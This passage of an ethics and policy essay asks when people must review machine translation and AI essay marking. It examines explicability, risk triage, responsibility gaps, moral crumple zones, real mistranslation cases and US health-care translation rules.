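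The second premise can also be challenged. If a student has the right to a fresh opinion and the new mark simply replaces the old one, the reviewer can mark the essay from scratch and ignore how the first mark arose. Many people would object that an appeal then gives the student a second chance at a lucky mark, since competent examiners often differ by a mark or two. If the board changes a mark only when the first marker made a mistake, the reviewer has to identify the mistake, and knowing what the first marker was thinking helps a great deal. The student also needs some idea of the reasons for the mark to decide whether to appeal.

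The right to contest a translation is little help to a patient who sees only the Polish letter. An easy remedy is to send the English original with it, so that a pharmacist or a bilingual neighbour can compare the two.

### Respect

1. We owe people a judgement that takes seriously what they were trying to say.
2. Sometimes that means recognising how people in their culture speak and argue.
3. Only a person can recognise another person in this way.
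4. Therefore a person should make the final decision.

The argument from respect is supposed to hold whatever the public has come to expect, so it is a stronger claim than that people like human markers. Busby (2024) reports that Bauckham called human oversight of marking "imperative" because the public still wanted it. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, goes a little further and describes exams as an implied social contract, under which students can legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their work. But the public's wishes change, and students' expectations would fade if exam boards announced years in advance that software would do the marking.

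Its third premise assumes that human readers are perceptive. An examiner who takes "be singing" for a mistake hasn't recognised anything about the student, and a system that interpreted the phrase correctly would grade her more fairly. Some people would also rather not have a person involved. For example, a patient from a small language community may prefer a machine to a translator who knows her family.

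Still, people sometimes want more than the right result. An asylum applicant who describes how her cousin hid her for a week is telling somebody about it, and she might reasonably feel cheated to learn that nobody who knew her language ever heard or read it. Few people feel this way about an appointment letter. The argument seems to support letting people choose a human in the cases that matter most to them, an option the patient with the well-connected translator could decline.

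### Are people any easier to explain?

Three of these arguments assume that a person can explain a decision, or recognise a meaning, in a way that a machine can't. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think this assumption overrates people. Hill, who rejects their argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets it out in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to complain that opaque AI should be more transparent.

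People often don't know why they decided as they did. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than a dishevelled one. The checker will give a reason, perhaps about income, and may sincerely believe it. Similarly, an examiner might lower an essay's mark because of the handwriting but give the reason as "no clear position".

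Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. They object to demands to see a system's inner workings, which nobody makes of a judge. When people justify a decision to each other, they pick out the main considerations in a few sentences, and Zerilli and colleagues think software should have to do the same. They criticise a House of Lords committee for proposing that regulators in fields such as medicine and law should be able to insist on more transparent AI even if it is less accurate.

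They also think human prejudice is harder to correct than bias in an automated system. Someone who has learned to fear an ethnic group may go on fearing it after seeing evidence that the fear is baseless, whereas developers can often fix a system trained on too few faces of one kind by adding more. They admit that this remedy fails if the data record past discrimination. For example, adding more essay marks that penalise dialect wouldn't help.

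The paper predates current language models, which readily produce the few sentences of reasons that Zerilli and colleagues ask for. Those sentences may have little to do with the mark, and Williamson warns that methods for explaining AI marks can mislead. An examiner's comments can mislead too, so this risk doesn't decide the dispute.

Bonezzi (2022) describes three experiments which suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that this double standard is justified in at least two kinds of situation.

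One reply is that we can find out why people decide as they do even when they can't tell us. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, points out that social norms and shared habits of thought explain many human decisions. For example, if examiners undermark dialect, we can explain it by how their schools taught them to think about grammar. Adams sees no reason to prefer an explanation that someone gives us to one that we find ourselves.

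Another reply concerns the duties of institutions. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* gives the example of a solicitor, whose clients often follow legal advice without hearing all the reasoning behind it. The solicitor still works under professional rules and must be ready to justify the advice if asked. Adams mentions a tradition in political thought, associated with John Rawls, in which giving reasons is a condition of being accountable. On a view like this, a body that automates its decisions takes on a duty to show that it can justify them. The fact that people explain themselves badly doesn't remove that duty, since appeal panels, second markers and written mark schemes exist largely to make up for those bad explanations.

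*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that people who state their reasons tend to hold themselves to them afterwards. An examiner who has written "no clear position" on one essay will feel some pressure to apply the same standard to the next. A comment that software generates alongside a mark needn't affect later marks.

These replies count against the claim that people and machines are equally opaque, but they compare an examiner inside an exam board with a machine on its own. A board could apply the same mark scheme, sampling and appeals to software. It could also test the software on 5,000 pairs of essays that differ only in dialect, which would be too many to give an examiner. And since language models learn from what people have written, the habits of thought that Adams mentions may also explain some of a model's prejudices. The remaining human advantage is mostly that people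 can be held to the reasons they give. That supports answerability and contestability more than any claim that we can observe how an examiner thinks.

### Cost and access

Even if the argument for human judgement is sound, the money it requires could be spent on something else. In the earlier example of 10,000 letters, carefully reviewing every letter at ten minutes each takes about 1,667 hours, roughly a year's work for one translator. A hospital might do more good by employing that person as an interpreter on the wards.

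Another argument against requiring human review is that it can reduce access to translation. Often nobody is going to pay a translator, so the choice is between raw machine translation and nothing. A rule that forbids unreviewed translation would then leave people with letters they can't read at all.

The strength of this argument depends on the language. Suppose that 100 patients receive discharge instructions in English that they can't read, and 40 of them find no one to explain them. In the study of discharge instructions described earlier, 24% of the complete sets that AI translated into Spanish had an error that could affect care. If the hospital sends raw Spanish translations, about 24 patients get a set with such an error, instead of 40 getting no advice. Raw translation then does less harm overall unless a faulty set is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as no advice. For Somali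 the figure was 97%, so on the same assumptions raw translation does more harm even if a faulty set is only as harmful as no advice.

This is a strict way to judge machine translation, because a set of instructions with one serious error may also contain a dozen correct ones. But a faulty set may well be worse than no translation. A patient who can't read her instructions knows it and may ring the ward, but if a fluent translation wrongly tells her to restart her blood thinner, she will probably do so.

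The claim that there is no alternative to machine translation also needs to be checked in each case. In December 2018, a police officer in Pennsylvania stopped a driver who spoke only Spanish and questioned him through Google Translate. The tool produced obvious nonsense, including something about a bear and a suitcase. The officer had a better option, a Spanish consent form in his vehicle, but he used the more convenient Google Translate to ask whether he could look in the driver's luggage, where he found marijuana. A court excluded the evidence and a higher court agreed, partly because the language barrier had affected the driver's ability to consent.

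### Sorting by risk

Most people who take both sides seriously favor some form of sorting. The translation scholar Anthony Pym, who co-wrote the earthquake study, calls it triage, the word for how hospital staff decide which patients to treat first. Translators give most of their attention to the texts in which an error would do the most damage and leave the rest largely to machines.

Robbins, a philosopher who opposes a general rule that AI must be explicable, similarly argues that requiring explanations for low-risk uses would lose the benefits of AI for no good reason. He also argues that an explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case we can write ordinary software and don't need AI. This argument doesn't fit marking very well. Examiners know that a good essay develops its argument, and they can check whether a comment about this is true,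 but nobody can write the rule as a simple program.

Whether to require a human to decide depends mostly on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, how soon the reader needs the text, and how much of its meaning depends on culture. The table applies these four criteria to five cases.

| Case | Harm from an error | Can someone undo it? | Time available | Cultural content | Who decides |
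|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood warning | Severe | No | Minutes | Some | Translators approve standard wording in advance |
| Consent form for surgery | Severe | Often not | Usually days | Some | A translator approves the form |
| Restaurant menu | Slight, except for allergies | Usually | Days | A lot | Software, except for the allergy information |
| Practice essay | Slight each time | Yes | Days | A lot | Software, with a teacher checking now and then |
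| University entrance exam | Serious | Slowly | Weeks | A lot | An examiner |

If the water is rising and there is no Vietnamese version of the flood warning, the authority should send the raw machine translation. But floods call for similar instructions each time, so translators can prepare sentences such as "move to higher ground" and "do not drive through water" in advance, and the software then only has to insert the name of the river. The authority should send anything new as a raw translation and correct it as soon as a translator has read it. Advance review would have caught the doorway instruction in the earthquake text, which had been on a government website long before anyone needed it urgently.

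Consent forms also take less work to check than it seems. A hospital uses the same form for thousands of patients, so one careful review is enough for all of them. What the surgeon adds in conversation differs each time and needs an interpreter.

Cultural content alone isn't a reason for a human to review a translation. Dish names on a menu are full of it, but a tourist who orders "husband and wife lung slices" and gets cold beef comes to no harm. A mistake about nuts could harm a tourist with an allergy, so somebody who reads both languages should check the line that mentions them.

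Bauckham was relaxed about AI feedback on practice essays. He told the House of Commons Education Committee that students who get it should check it with an experienced teacher. He praised Reading College, where a teacher with a large class of students retaking GCSE English had built an AI tool to help mark their work. Without the tool, the students would have waited longer for comments, so this is the argument from access again. The risk is that small harms add up. If the software marks down a student's proverbs every week, she may stop using them before the exam, where an examiner might have valued them.

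A wrong mark in an entrance exam can delay a student by a year, and the university has weeks to get it right, so a person should decide. Williamson says that AI marking needs more evidence when the stakes are higher and when the AI has more effect on the result. She adds that exams which repeat similar tasks with similar candidates are most likely to justify the expense of gathering that evidence. A bigger role for software might therefore be justified sooner in a large English test than in a history paper with new questions every summer.

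A weakness of triage is that someone has to sort the texts before anyone has read them properly. A missed appointment might end an asylum applicant's case, even though the appointment letter seems trivial. The body that sorts the texts also saves money every time it calls one low-risk. It would help to ask people from the community concerned what the reader will do based on the text, since they are more likely to know.

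### A system better than any available person

Suppose good tests have shown that a system makes fewer cultural errors than any person an organisation could hire. Out of 10,000 official letters, it gets 20 seriously wrong, while the best available translators would get 100 seriously wrong. The tests also show that it marks essays just as well, and treats dialect and proverbs as the mark scheme requires. Nobody has such evidence about any current system, but the case is useful because it removes the most obvious reason for human judgement.

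Requiring a person to approve each letter could now do harm. Suppose the reviewer catches 14 of the 20 errors (70%) but also spoils one correct letter in 200, perhaps by changing a correct "cousin" to "brother". The reviewer would then miss six errors and add about 50, so about 56 faulty letters would go out instead of 20. Review would reduce the total only if the reviewer spoiled fewer than about one correct letter in 700.

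If the system is reliable, as we have supposed, the argument from understanding fails, because it rested on doubts about reliability in untested cases. People are still needed to check the system, because slang and institutions change, and only people who know the culture can tell whether it has kept up. Williamson lists the loss of marking expertise among the risks of using AI. An exam board would want some examiners to keep marking a sample of scripts, if only to maintain their ability to do so. These checks don't require a person to decide every case, though the argument from understanding still applies to asylum interviews translated by today's systems.

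The argument from answerability still holds, but in a weaker form. Bauckham writes that a marking system might be "technically perfect" and still fail if people don't know who is responsible when something goes wrong. Someone must answer for the decision to use the system and be able to get an individual case looked at. That person can do both without having approved the letter or awarded the mark beforehand.

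The argument from contestability holds up best. Twenty people in every 10,000 still get a seriously wrong letter, and it doesn't help them that a translator would have made more such errors. Appealing to a reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still help them, because appeals aren't a random sample. If 50 people query their letters and 10 of those letters really are wrong, the same reviewer corrects seven and will probably spoil none. People who appeal also bring information the system never had, for example that the man in question is an uncle's son. This supports a right to have a capable person review the result, with the power to change it, but no longer supports the original conclusion that a person must decide first.

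The argument from respect still holds for the few decisions in which people are partly asking to be heard. An asylum applicant could sensibly choose Meera over the better system, knowing that Meera makes more mistakes, but it would be much harder for someone else to justify making that choice on the applicant's behalf.

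## Who is responsible when the output is wrong

Even the imaginary system that makes only 20 serious errors in 10,000 letters leaves 20 people with a wrong letter. Each of them may want an explanation, an apology, money, or a promise that it won't happen again, and these may have to come from different people. We call anyone who owes one of these things "responsible", so two people can disagree about who is responsible when they are asking different questions.

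### One consent form

Suppose a surgeon writes a consent form for an operation on the womb that includes the sentence "After this operation you may not have children," meaning that the patient might be unable to. A hospital manager has decided that software can translate such forms without a translator checking them. In the Polish version, the sentence means that the patient isn't allowed to have children. The patient, Ewa, takes this as advice to avoid pregnancy while she recovers and signs the form in front of a nurse who reads no Polish. A year later she learns that the operation has made her infertile.

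Anything that made a difference to the outcome is causally responsible for it. Here that includes the software, the surgeon's ambiguous sentence, and the manager's decision. Causal responsibility does not imply fault, since even a storm can be causally responsible for a flood.

Role responsibility means the duties that come with a job. The surgeon has to make sure her patient understands the operation, and the manager has to supply forms that patients can read. They would have failed in these duties even if Ewa had guessed the right meaning.

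Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to the people it affects. Ewa can ask the surgeon why nobody told her about the risk in words she understood. The surgeon owes her an answer even if not at fault.

People deserve blame only if they could have acted differently and knew, or should have known, what might happen. The manager deserves a lot of blame if a colleague had warned him that the software garbled medical forms. The nurse probably deserves little, though she could have asked for an interpreter.

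Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. In *Ethics and machine translation*, Moorkens (2022) writes that liability can only refer to human behaviour, so a person must bear the responsibility when software introduces a harmful error. An organisation can count as a person in law, so the hospital may have to pay Ewa even if none of its staff deserve much blame.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that AI can weaken several kinds of responsibility at once. It can leave nobody to blame, make it harder for people to explain their actions to each other, and make it harder for citizens to get explanations from public bodies. It can also leave the people who build and use a system unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or unable to fulfil it. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others.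 If the hospital's insurer pays Ewa, she may still never learn why the form was wrong, and the manager may keep using the software as before.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of control and knowledge for being held responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn would create such gaps:

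1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for using it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on its experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
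4. Therefore it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.
5. People won't give up such machines.
6. Therefore nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. He illustrates the third with a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually work well on average, but couldn't have predicted or prevented this wait.

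Matthias rejects the idea of having an expert check what the machine does. He discusses this in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If every machine could have an expert beside it, he argues, nobody would need the machine. The same argument might apply to a hospital that uses translation software because it has no Polish translator.

But Matthias also counts supervision as impossible when the obstacle is cost, which lets organisations off too easily. A consent form needs only one careful review, which would cost the hospital very little per patient. If the manager chose not to pay for it, he can be held responsible for that choice.

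The third premise fits current translation and scoring software less well than it fits the lift. Matthias was most concerned with machines that keep learning while people use them, but most translation and scoring models don't change until the developer releases a new version. A hospital can therefore test the version it will use. It still can't test every sentence, and nobody can look inside the network to find a faulty rule about "may not", so the premise still holds in a weaker form.

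The argument is weakest in the step from the third premise to the fourth. The manager couldn't predict that this sentence would go wrong, but he could predict that some would. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, but we still blame him because he chose to drink before driving. Matthias says statistics don't help, since knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee anything about a particular lift. That is true, but the manager can still be to blame for taking a risk without asking how big it was. If he had asked, and had good evidence that only one form in 10,000 would be wrong, it would be much harder to blame him for that one.

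Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that learning machines created the problem. In a large organisation, many people may each contribute a little to a harm that none of them could have foreseen or prevented alone, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Ewa's hospital could have caused the same harm with a badly printed phrasebook. They think AI adds more people to the chain, along with software whose workings are hard to explain. They also reject the opposite view, that existing ideas of blame and liability can deal with AI without much difficulty.

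Even if the whole argument succeeds, Ewa could still be compensated. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law can require an organisation to pay without finding that anyone deserves blame. He also notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can share the cost through insurance and taxes.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice people often find someone to blame, and it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

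One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported that human error was the main cause. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so the operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the part that failed first.

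Sometimes the rules for approving a system guarantee that the human gets the blame. Elish points out that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If it does so and the plane still crashes, only the pilot can be at fault under those rules. A company that sells a translation tool "for use with human review" has the same protection, because the reviewer should have caught any errors.

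The operator isn't always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that they had received no dose. The technicians couldn't have known, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects operators to become "crumple zones", taking the blame for a system's failure, mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which they seemed able to act. She is writing about public perceptions of blame, especially in the United States, not legal liability.

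Moorkens describes a scenario that could put a post-editor in this position. A translation company moves a translator to post-editing and cuts her rate per word by 30%, because she now works about 30% faster. She earns less per hour as a result. If she used to translate 500 words an hour at 10p each, she earned £50. At 650 words an hour and 7p each, she earns £45.50. To get back to £50, she has to edit about 714 words an hour, which leaves her about five seconds per word instead of seven.

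If the translator misses the error in Ewa's form, some blame is fair, particularly for a sentence about fertility. Unlike the nurse, she can read both languages and change any word, and she knew the rate when she took the job. But the company chose the software and set the rate, and freelance translators usually have little power to negotiate. If the company tells the hospital that "a professional approved the text" and stops giving her work, it is using her as a crumple zone.

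It is reasonable to hold a post-editor mainly responsible for a missed error if most competent post-editors, working at the speed her pay rate is based on, would have caught it. Otherwise, the company made the failure likely and should take most of the blame. The company could find out how many post-editors catch such errors by planting known ones in ordinary jobs.

An examiner who confirms machine marks can also be blamed for errors he had little chance to correct. Suppose he confirms 200 marks in a day, including a 12 for an essay that deserved 19. After an appeal, the exam board finds his name next to the 12. If he had time to read the essay and was free to change the mark, he deserves the blame. But if the board gave him two minutes for each script and sent examiners for retraining when they disagreed with the software too often, it made it very difficult for him to use his own judgement,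 even though it recorded all 200 marks as his judgements.

If the gap is only a mark or two, it may be impossible to show that the grader made a mistake. The post-editor lacks this defence, because a translation such as "not allowed to have children" is wrong whoever reads it.

### Control that traces to a person

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems for "meaningful human control", an approach Santoni de Sio developed earlier with Jeroen van den Hoven. One of its conditions is that a system must respond to the reasons that matter in the situation. The imaginary program that awarded one mark per hundred words fails this condition, because the examiners weren't rewarding length.

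The other part requires the system's behaviour to trace back to at least one person, involved in designing or using it, who understands what it can do and what effects it might have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects because of their role.

Nobody in Ewa's case meets this condition. An engineer at the software company may know that the system handles "may not" badly, but she doesn't know that a hospital uses it for consent forms. The nurse knows that patients rely on her but not how the software fails. The manager knows that the forms are his job but has never seen an error rate. Together they have most of the necessary knowledge, but none of them has enough to be in control.

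The hospital could fix this by giving the job to a head of language services who has seen test results for Polish and knows that patients will hold her to account. She wouldn't have to approve every letter, so the condition is easier to meet than a rule that a person must make each decision. But naming someone on an organisation chart isn't enough to meet it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make this point about military commanders, who may be formally responsible for an autonomous weapon without understanding it or feeling responsible for what it does.

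People can also be responsible for agreeing to the work in the first place. Before working with a system, they should check whether it will let them do their job properly, and its designers should make that check possible. On this view, the post-editor may be at fault for agreeing to edit consent forms at 714 words an hour, even if she had no real chance of catching the error once she started. How fair this is depends on whether she could afford to turn down the work.

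The condition doesn't guarantee good results. A manager who knows the software is bad at Polish and uses it anyway to save money still meets the part about people, although it is at least clear who is responsible for the errors.

It is less clear how much the responsible person must understand. No engineer can fully explain why a network produced one Polish phrase rather than another, so if the condition required such an explanation, probably no modern translation system would meet it. If it requires only knowing the error rates, the typical failures and what they could do to a patient, a competent manager could learn enough. The second reading is more useful, and it would still rule out a lot of current practice.

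### What each party controls and what it has agreed to

Developers decide how to train and test a system, and they can correct an error for every user at once, but they usually don't know who is using it or for what. Their terms leave most of the risk with the user. Samsung, which sells phones that translate calls, makes no promises about the "accuracy, completeness or reliability" of what its AI features produce. Apple tells people not to use its translation app where a mistake could hurt them, or to diagnose or treat illness.

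Such terms may protect a developer from liability, but they don't settle who is to blame. A developer that knows hospitals use its product and advertises its accuracy can't escape blame just by adding a disclaimer. The terms also strengthen the case against the hospital. Apple warns against medical use, so a manager who chooses its app for consent forms can hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

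In *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a book on machine translation in public services, Vieira accepts that developers may be unable to guarantee accuracy. But he says they could be open about their tools' limits, and that many make inflated claims instead. He doubts that large companies will hold themselves accountable.

The deployer (the hospital, court, school or exam board) decides whether to use the software, for which texts, and who checks the output. It also knows, or could find out, what the reader will do with the result. Vieira's *AI Translation in Critical Services* quotes a mental health advocate who, in a UK survey from 2019, reported using Google Translate to explain to patients detained under the Mental Health Act what rights they had. The advocate had learned from an interpreter that the written information was "almost unintelligible".

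Some of the blame may lie with the advocate's employer. The foreword to *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (Vieira, 2024) describes frontline staff's use of such tools as largely unnoticed and unregulated. In his later book, Vieira argues that an organisation which has never discussed machine translation with its staff can't fairly expect them to take individual responsibility for misusing it. An employer may not know what its staff are doing, but ignorance is a poor excuse because finding out is part of its role.

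Some organizations that publish automatic translations try to pass the risk on to the reader with a notice that the text may contain errors. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Virginia Health Department's website said in English only that nobody would be forced to be vaccinated. Google's software translated this into Spanish as a statement that vaccination wasn't required, which readers could easily take to mean that they didn't need it. They couldn't have known from a general warning which sentence to distrust, and they had no other version to read.

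A translation company chooses the method and usually knows more about it than its client does. Moorkens says clients depend on this expertise and should know when machine translation is part of the process, but he cites research in which some project managers preferred not to know whether their translators used it. A contract can state whether the company may use machine translation, who checks the result and who pays for errors. Similarly, a contractor that scores exams runs the software and sees the statistics, so it can often spot a faulty batch before anyone else.

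Some translations come with a signed certificate of accuracy. Typically the signer declares that they are competent in both languages and that the translation is complete and accurate. This gives the reader a named person who can answer for the text. But an employee who signs for machine output he can't read is making a false statement. His signature doesn't make anyone more responsible for the content, and it gives the reader less reason to check it.

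Individual translators may be in breach of contract if they are negligent or fail in their duty of care to the client, according to Moorkens. Professional indemnity insurance can cover such claims, subject to the policy's limits and exclusions. A translator who pastes a confidential form into a free online tool takes a further risk, because the terms of such tools let the provider use the text. Insurance also only changes who pays, so Ewa would still need someone to explain what happened, which the insurer can't do.

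The end user has the least control. A tourist who points his phone at a menu has chosen the tool and can reasonably bear most of the risk. Ewa didn't choose the software used on her form, and unless somebody told her, she didn't know a machine had translated it.

### Who took the blame in real cases

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker who had posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer with "good morning" written in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police released him after a few hours, and Facebook apologised.

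This error was partly cultural, because an Arabic speaker would have recognised the everyday greeting. Facebook caused the false translation and took much of the public blame. But the police's failure seems worse, because they decided to arrest him and could have asked an Arabic speaker first. In a moral crumple zone, blame falls on the people closest to the decision, but here it moved away from them.

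In July 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted condolences in Kannada after the death of the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta's software mistranslated the post to say that he himself had died. He complained publicly, and Meta apologised and said that it had fixed the problem. Confusing the mourner with the dead person is a plain error, recognisable without any knowledge of Indian culture. Meta had both built and deployed the software, so it could not blame another company.

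A judge rejected an Afghan woman's claim for asylum in the United States because her written statement seemed to contradict her interviews. She had said in the interviews that she went through an event alone, but the statement said "we". A translator later found that software had changed "I" to "we" throughout the statement. This was also a plain error, but it had the same effect as translating *bhai* as "brother". The judge took the software's mistake as evidence that she was unreliable, so she, the end user, was the crumple zone.

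In Massachusetts in 2025, automated scoring gave wrong marks to about 1,400 essays from the state's school tests. A teacher in Lowell had no formal part in the scoring, but she could see both the essays and the marks, and she noticed that some marks didn't fit. The testing contractor, Cognia, then had the affected essays rescored. Officials described the cause as a technical problem, which would make it a plain error and not a misreading of culturally marked writing.

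None of these four cases is known to have led to compensation. In the Pennsylvania case described earlier, where a police officer used Google Translate to ask for consent to a search, the state, as the deployer, lost its evidence instead. The court's ruling didn't depend on whether Google had done anything wrong.

When a human interpreter makes a mistake, it is easier to find someone to dismiss or sue. In Portland in 2011, a man called 911 because his wife couldn't breathe. He gave his address in Spanish as 2601 111th Avenue, but the interpreter told the operator 2600 101st Avenue, and the ambulance went to the wrong place. His wife died three days later, and a lawsuit sought up to $3 million.

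In another 911 call, from New Orleans, an interpreter told the operator that a Spanish-speaking man who said he had been shot was "acting". The man had been shot, though he survived. The interpreting company said the interpreter had breached protocol and no longer worked for it. This was over-interpretation by a human. Dismissing the interpreter may have been right, but it doesn't show whether the company had trained its staff properly.

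### A translated answer with a machine's mark

The same questions become harder when an organisation joins two systems. Asha, an invented pupil who recently moved to England from India, is allowed to answer a school history test in Hindi. Asked why the Gunpowder Plot of 1605 failed, she explains that somebody close to the plotters gave them away, and adds a Hindi proverb about the insider who brings down Lanka. The proverb means that betrayal from within can destroy anything. It refers to the *Ramayana*, an ancient epic in which the brother of Lanka's demon king helps the king's enemies defeat him.

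The school's software translates the proverb as "The house spy demolished Sri Lanka." A second program, supplied by a contractor, gives the English text 2 out of 6 because the answer seems confused and irrelevant. Asha's teacher, who doesn't read Hindi, sees the English version and the score and confirms the mark. A history teacher who read Hindi would have given her 5.

The translation contains a cultural error, and the scoring program marks the bad translation accurately, so the contractor can truthfully say that its product worked. The three accounts of responsibility lead to different conclusions at each step.

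| Step | Matthias's argument | Elish's warning about blame | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Nobody is to blame, since nobody could predict this error | People will probably overlook the developer | The developer is responsible if it understood the risks of using its tool for marking |
| Scoring | Nobody is to blame, for the same reason | The contractor can say that the mark fits the English | The contractor is responsible if it knew that it was scoring translations and how that could affect marks |
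| Confirmation | The teacher isn't to blame for the Hindi, which he couldn't check | The teacher is likely to get the blame, as the last person to approve the mark | The teacher knows his role but may not understand either system |
| Decision to combine the systems | The head teacher couldn't predict the error, but could foresee that some would occur | People may overlook her too, because she never saw the answer | The head teacher is responsible if she understood the risk. If nobody did, the school wasn't in control |

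The head teacher seems to deserve the most blame. She decided to join the two systems and to give the final check to someone who couldn't read the original. She could have seen the danger without understanding neural networks, by asking a Hindi speaker to mark ten answers and comparing the results. If she didn't ask, she is also to blame for not knowing.

The teacher deserves some blame as well, because Sri Lanka seemed out of place in an answer about an English plot in 1605, and he could have asked Asha what she meant. But if the software had left out the proverb and weakened her explanation to "the plan became known", the translation would have looked like a thin but ordinary answer worth 2, and he would have had no reason to ask. His blame depends on whether the error was visible in English, which was a matter of luck.

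The developer and the contractor carry less blame if they stated clearly what their products were for. If the developer's terms ruled out using the tool for assessment, the school accepted the risk of errors when it ignored them. If the contractor advertised its program as suitable for "pupils writing in any language", it shares the blame with the school, because it encouraged the use that failed.

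Whoever is to blame, the school owes Asha an explanation of her mark. It can give her one only if it kept her Hindi answer alongside the translation and the mark. Without the original, nobody can tell a bad answer from a bad translation, and even a teacher who reads Hindi can't correct her mark.

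## What laws and regulators require

Legal requirements depend on the country, the kind of institution, and whether the software translates or marks. If Ewa had signed her consent form in an American hospital, federal rules would have required a qualified translator to check the Polish first. No comparable rule covers the history test at Asha's school. If her answer had been part of a GCSE, though, Ofqual could have asked whether her teacher's confirmation was enough to make the mark a human decision.

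### Translation in US health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform law of 2010, prohibits discrimination in health care on several grounds, including national origin. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this ban to people with limited English. Its regulations bind nearly every hospital, clinic and insurer in the country, because nearly all receive federal money.

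The clause on machine translation, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language". The clause was still in force on 20 July 2026, according to *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in the eCFR, the official online edition of the federal regulations.

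The letter about the blood thinner needs review because accuracy is essential. In a law firm's briefing, *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, Nguyen (2026) expects many health care documents to meet at least one of the conditions for review. A hospital could probably send out parking directions without review.

HHS explained its choices in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's journal of new rules. Some commenters on the draft wanted a translator to check every machine translation, while insurers and other providers argued that the technology could cut costs. HHS chose the narrower requirement to balance the two positions. It also recommended, but did not require, that hospitals warn patients that an unreviewed translation may contain errors.

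In an emergency, such as when a paramedic has no other way to talk to a patient, HHS accepts that it may be reasonable to use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the output as soon as practicable.

**What the reviewer must do.** Under eCFR's *Definitions*, a qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in both written languages, follow the profession's ethical principles, and be able to translate without changes, omissions or additions while preserving the original's "tone, sentiment, and emotional level." The HHS Office for Civil Rights' guidance letter, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), adds that employees don't qualify just by calling themselves fluent.

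The regulations don't define "review" or set a minimum time for it. In an earlier version, quoted by the translation industry news site Slator, HHS accepted automated translation only if a qualified translator "reviewed the translation for accuracy and edited it as needed", which is post-editing. The current clause doesn't mention editing, though review would be pointless if the errors weren't corrected.

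The definition of machine translation covers only translation done without a qualified translator's help or review, so a text no longer counts as machine translation once such a translator has reviewed it, however hurriedly. A separate clause still requires the hospital's language services to be accurate. If a translator approved the faulty Polish letter after a 30-second review, the hospital might have met the review requirement but broken the accuracy requirement.

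The condition on "non-literal" language clearly covers idioms, proverbs and puns. A leaflet that tells patients they will be "back on their feet" in a week needs a translator's review for that phrase alone. But many culture-specific terms are literal, such as *niangjia*, which names a family, and *bhai*, which names a relative. The condition also depends only on the source text, so it wouldn't cover an entirely literal English leaflet that recommends the scent of jasmine to Indonesian patients. A hospital would have to get that leaflet reviewed only if one of the other conditions applied.

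When a review does take place, the translator's duties cover more of the cultural meaning. The duty to preserve tone, for example, should rule out addressing an elderly Polish patient with the informal *ty*. HHS called cultural competency "a key factor" in accurate translation and noted that a Spanish word may mean different things to people from Puerto Rico and Mexico. But it wrote this in its explanation of the rule, not in the rule itself, and it declined to require translators to come from the communities they serve.

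**AI interpreting of speech.** The definition describes machine translation as "text-based", sometimes with audio input or output. HHS wrote in 2024 that this includes speech. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) read it the same way in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, a guide from the advocacy group National Health Law Program. Nguyen thinks it is unclear whether the rules cover AI interpreting. Many voice tools fit the definition because they turn speech into text, translate the text and read out the result, but a model that converts speech directly into speech arguably doesn't fit it.

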